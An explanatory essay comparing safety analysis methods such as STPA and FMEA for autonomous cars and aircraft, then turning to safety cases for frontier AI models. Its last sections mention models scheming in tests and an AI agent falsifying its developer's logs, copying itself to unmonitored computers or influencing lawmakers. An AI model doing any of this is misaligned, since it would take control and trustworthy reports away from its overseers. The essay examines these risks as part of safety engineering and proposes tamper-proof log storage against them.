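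*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares safety analysis methods in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group had two hours per system and used a different method for each.

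| Method | Share of all the safety requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they show only how the total number of listed requirements divides among the methods. A longer list may contain more trivial items. Nobody had a list of correct answers, so the experiment could not measure what each method missed. The classification of requirement types came partly from Leveson's book, which may have favoured her method.

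The STPA groups listed about a third more requirements than the FMEA groups but took about a quarter longer, so they found only slightly more requirements per hour. They also used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. This is modest evidence that STPA finds more requirements, because there were only three group reports for each method and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The results do not show that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners.

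In a study for the FAA, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), about 20 experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation regulator and the United Nations' aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that other teams had already analysed by the standard process. Before learning which problems had come up in service, the experts found real flaws that those teams had overlooked. Most also thought STPA would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current methods do.

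Newcomers to a method found flaws that professional teams had missed, which is impressive. But the systems seem to have had known problems in service, so the standard process was unlikely to look good. The experts judged the 737 MAX after its accidents, when the cause was widely known. The conclusions also come largely from surveys, the exercises were much smaller than a full certification project, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

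Other studies show that STPA is usable, but not that it is better. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman applied it to a collision-avoidance system and found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step with moderate effort, but did not compare it with a second method. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, combined STPA with FMEA and another older method in a study of car brakes and used the results to suggest tests.

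Combining them makes sense because STPA can miss hazards too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that its control diagram does not usually show which parts are physically close together or how a fire would spread. An STPA team could therefore miss the possibility of one fire burning through two brake cables, which aviation's common-cause analysis is designed to find. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

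### Probabilities, stopping points and analysts

One criticism of STPA is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that a probability makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that the behavior of software and people does not. They also point out that calculated probabilities can be very wrong. For example, the maker of one aircraft battery calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

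The reply works well for mistakes in ordinary software, which is why aviation assigns software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. It works less well for a learned detector, because engineers can estimate how often the detector will miss someone across the varied images the car encounters. They need these estimates to decide how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one missed pedestrian. STPA ranks its results by the severity of the loss, which doesn't help with this decision because a needless stop and a missed pedestrian can both kill.

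Another criticism is that analysts cannot tell when they have finished. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are provably complete. That is plausible, but the scenarios in step 4 have no natural end, and some of the handbook's lists of causes finish with "etc." Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should help them notice an empty category, but it cannot prove that nobody has overlooked a scenario. An FMEA is finished when every part has its row, but a full table can still omit cases such as the person hidden by the bonnet.

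STPA also depends heavily on who does it. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a team normally needs a facilitator with years of experience on large STPA projects. They add that any safety analysis depends on the competence of the people who perform it, which is true, but experienced people are harder to find for a newer method. A useful test would be to give the same system to several STPA teams and count the hazards that every team found. If the lists differed widely, a regulator could not rely on any one of them.

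### York links the component to the system

York researchers have published complementary guidance for a machine-learning component (AMLAS, 2021) and for the autonomous system around it (SACE, 2022). The system argument describes where the car will operate, what could go wrong there, and what each part must therefore do. The component argument supports one of these requirements with evidence about the training data, the model, its tests and its installation in the car.

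For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 39 metres to react and stop gently. The system argument might therefore require the detector to report any pedestrian at that distance. The detector's developers would turn this into measurable targets, such as how many people it may miss at night, and collect data to test them. Suppose they find the detector works reliably only up to 30 metres in rain. They can't simply relax the target, because the system argument depends on it. But the system's engineers could limit the car to 43 kilometres an hour in rain, so that it can stop just as gently within 30 metres.

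The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, sets out a similar scheme in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* and compares it with AMLAS. Its objectives cover the individual computation, the architecture that has to tolerate the computation's errors, and the whole vehicle or product. The group says its objectives are based more on theory than on practical experience and have not yet been proven in use.

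Linking the two arguments helps only if the right requirements pass between them. If nobody working on the system thinks of a person hidden by the bonnet, the detector's developers never receive a requirement about it, and both arguments can still look complete. York's approach therefore still needs a good way to find hazards, which STPA could provide. Component levels are still useful because engineers have to decide how carefully to build each part, but they can't treat a set of correct levels as evidence that the whole car is safe.

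### What engineers would do differently

If interactions matter this much, engineers need to write down, for each part, what they assume about the parts it interacts with. The table gives some examples for the car.

| Interface | Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Detector to braking software | "No person" refers only to the area the camera can see | A programmer treats it as "the road is clear" |
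| Braking software to brakes | The brakes reach full force in 0.2 seconds | A new supplier's brakes are slower |
| Car to traffic behind | Drivers usually leave room for a hard stop | The service expands to a road full of lorries |
| Car to remote operator | Someone answers within 30 seconds | The fleet doubles but the staff does not |

Such a list is most useful after an update. Suppose the developers make the detector wait until a person appears in five consecutive images instead of two. The detector would raise fewer false alarms and score better in its own tests. But at ten images a second, the car would start to brake 0.3 seconds later, after travelling another 4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. The engineers could repeat the analysis without starting again, because the losses and the control diagram would be the same. They could concentrate on the commands that depend on the detector's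 timing.

Monitoring can cover the assumptions as well as crashes. The car could record how closely other vehicles follow it and how long remote operators take to answer. An assumption will usually prove false many times before somebody gets hurt, so these records can give an earlier warning than accident figures. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that a system count as assured only while such work continues, with new checks at intervals and after important events.

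Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole system. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a robot for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it. A named owner could prevent this, but only with the authority to change any team's work or stop the service. Giving one agent similar authority was also the most reliable remedy in the experiments with teams of AI agents.

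However, companies may not want to know about the problems that a newer method finds. Experts in the FAA study noted that a manufacturer has little reason to show these problems to regulators, because doing so could delay approval. If regulators asked every manufacturer for such an analysis, the careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Some developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have included safety cases in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the research behind these cases takes the term from older industries but leaves out much of the method. This criticism comes from York, as do AMLAS and SACE.

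Their main objection is that a typical frontier safety case concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe. They say an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

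Under this proposal, a developer would keep a log of hazards, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. For each hazard, the developer would remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, restrict who can use it and watch for misuse. A named risk owner would then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.

This would be an improvement, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Assurance therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than it would for an engine, however careful the earlier decisions were.

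It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough. Feakins and colleagues leave blank the figures for how well each protection works in their example argument. They mention a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in tests, and suggest that a developer might accept what remains. If the rate in real use were 0.5 per cent, a model that performed a million tasks a day would scheme 5,000 times daily. The real rate may be far lower, since such tests are designed to provoke the behaviour, but no standard sets an acceptable rate. The risk owner would also be accepting a danger that falls mostly on other people.

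The supplier may also change one of these models without telling the companies that build products on it. A hospital could assure a drug-dose adviser in March, and by April the adviser could be running on a different model. Lee and colleagues note that this undermines the usual assumption that the system in use is the one that passed its assessment. If the supplier agrees, the hospital could stay on a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one.

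STPA should work reasonably well for a product like the dose adviser. The loss is harm to a patient, the doctor and pharmacist are controllers, and one unsafe command is a prescription for ten times the right dose. For the general-purpose model, even step 1 is difficult, because the possible losses range from harm caused by bad medical advice to harm caused by a weapon the model helped someone build.

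Step 2 may be even harder, because it assumes that analysts can draw who controls whom. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, points out that a capable AI agent could act on the people and systems meant to control it. The agent could falsify the logs its developer reads, copy itself to computers nobody monitors, or influence the politicians who write the rules. STPA can account for false feedback, and its handbook tells analysts to consider how an adversary might tamper with each signal. But analysts still have to think of the ways an agent might do this, and a very capable agent may find others.

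Developers can make the control diagram more dependable by enforcing parts of it. For example, they can store an agent's logs on a separate computer where the agent has no permission to change them. Engineers can test that restriction by conventional means, without predicting what the model will try to do.
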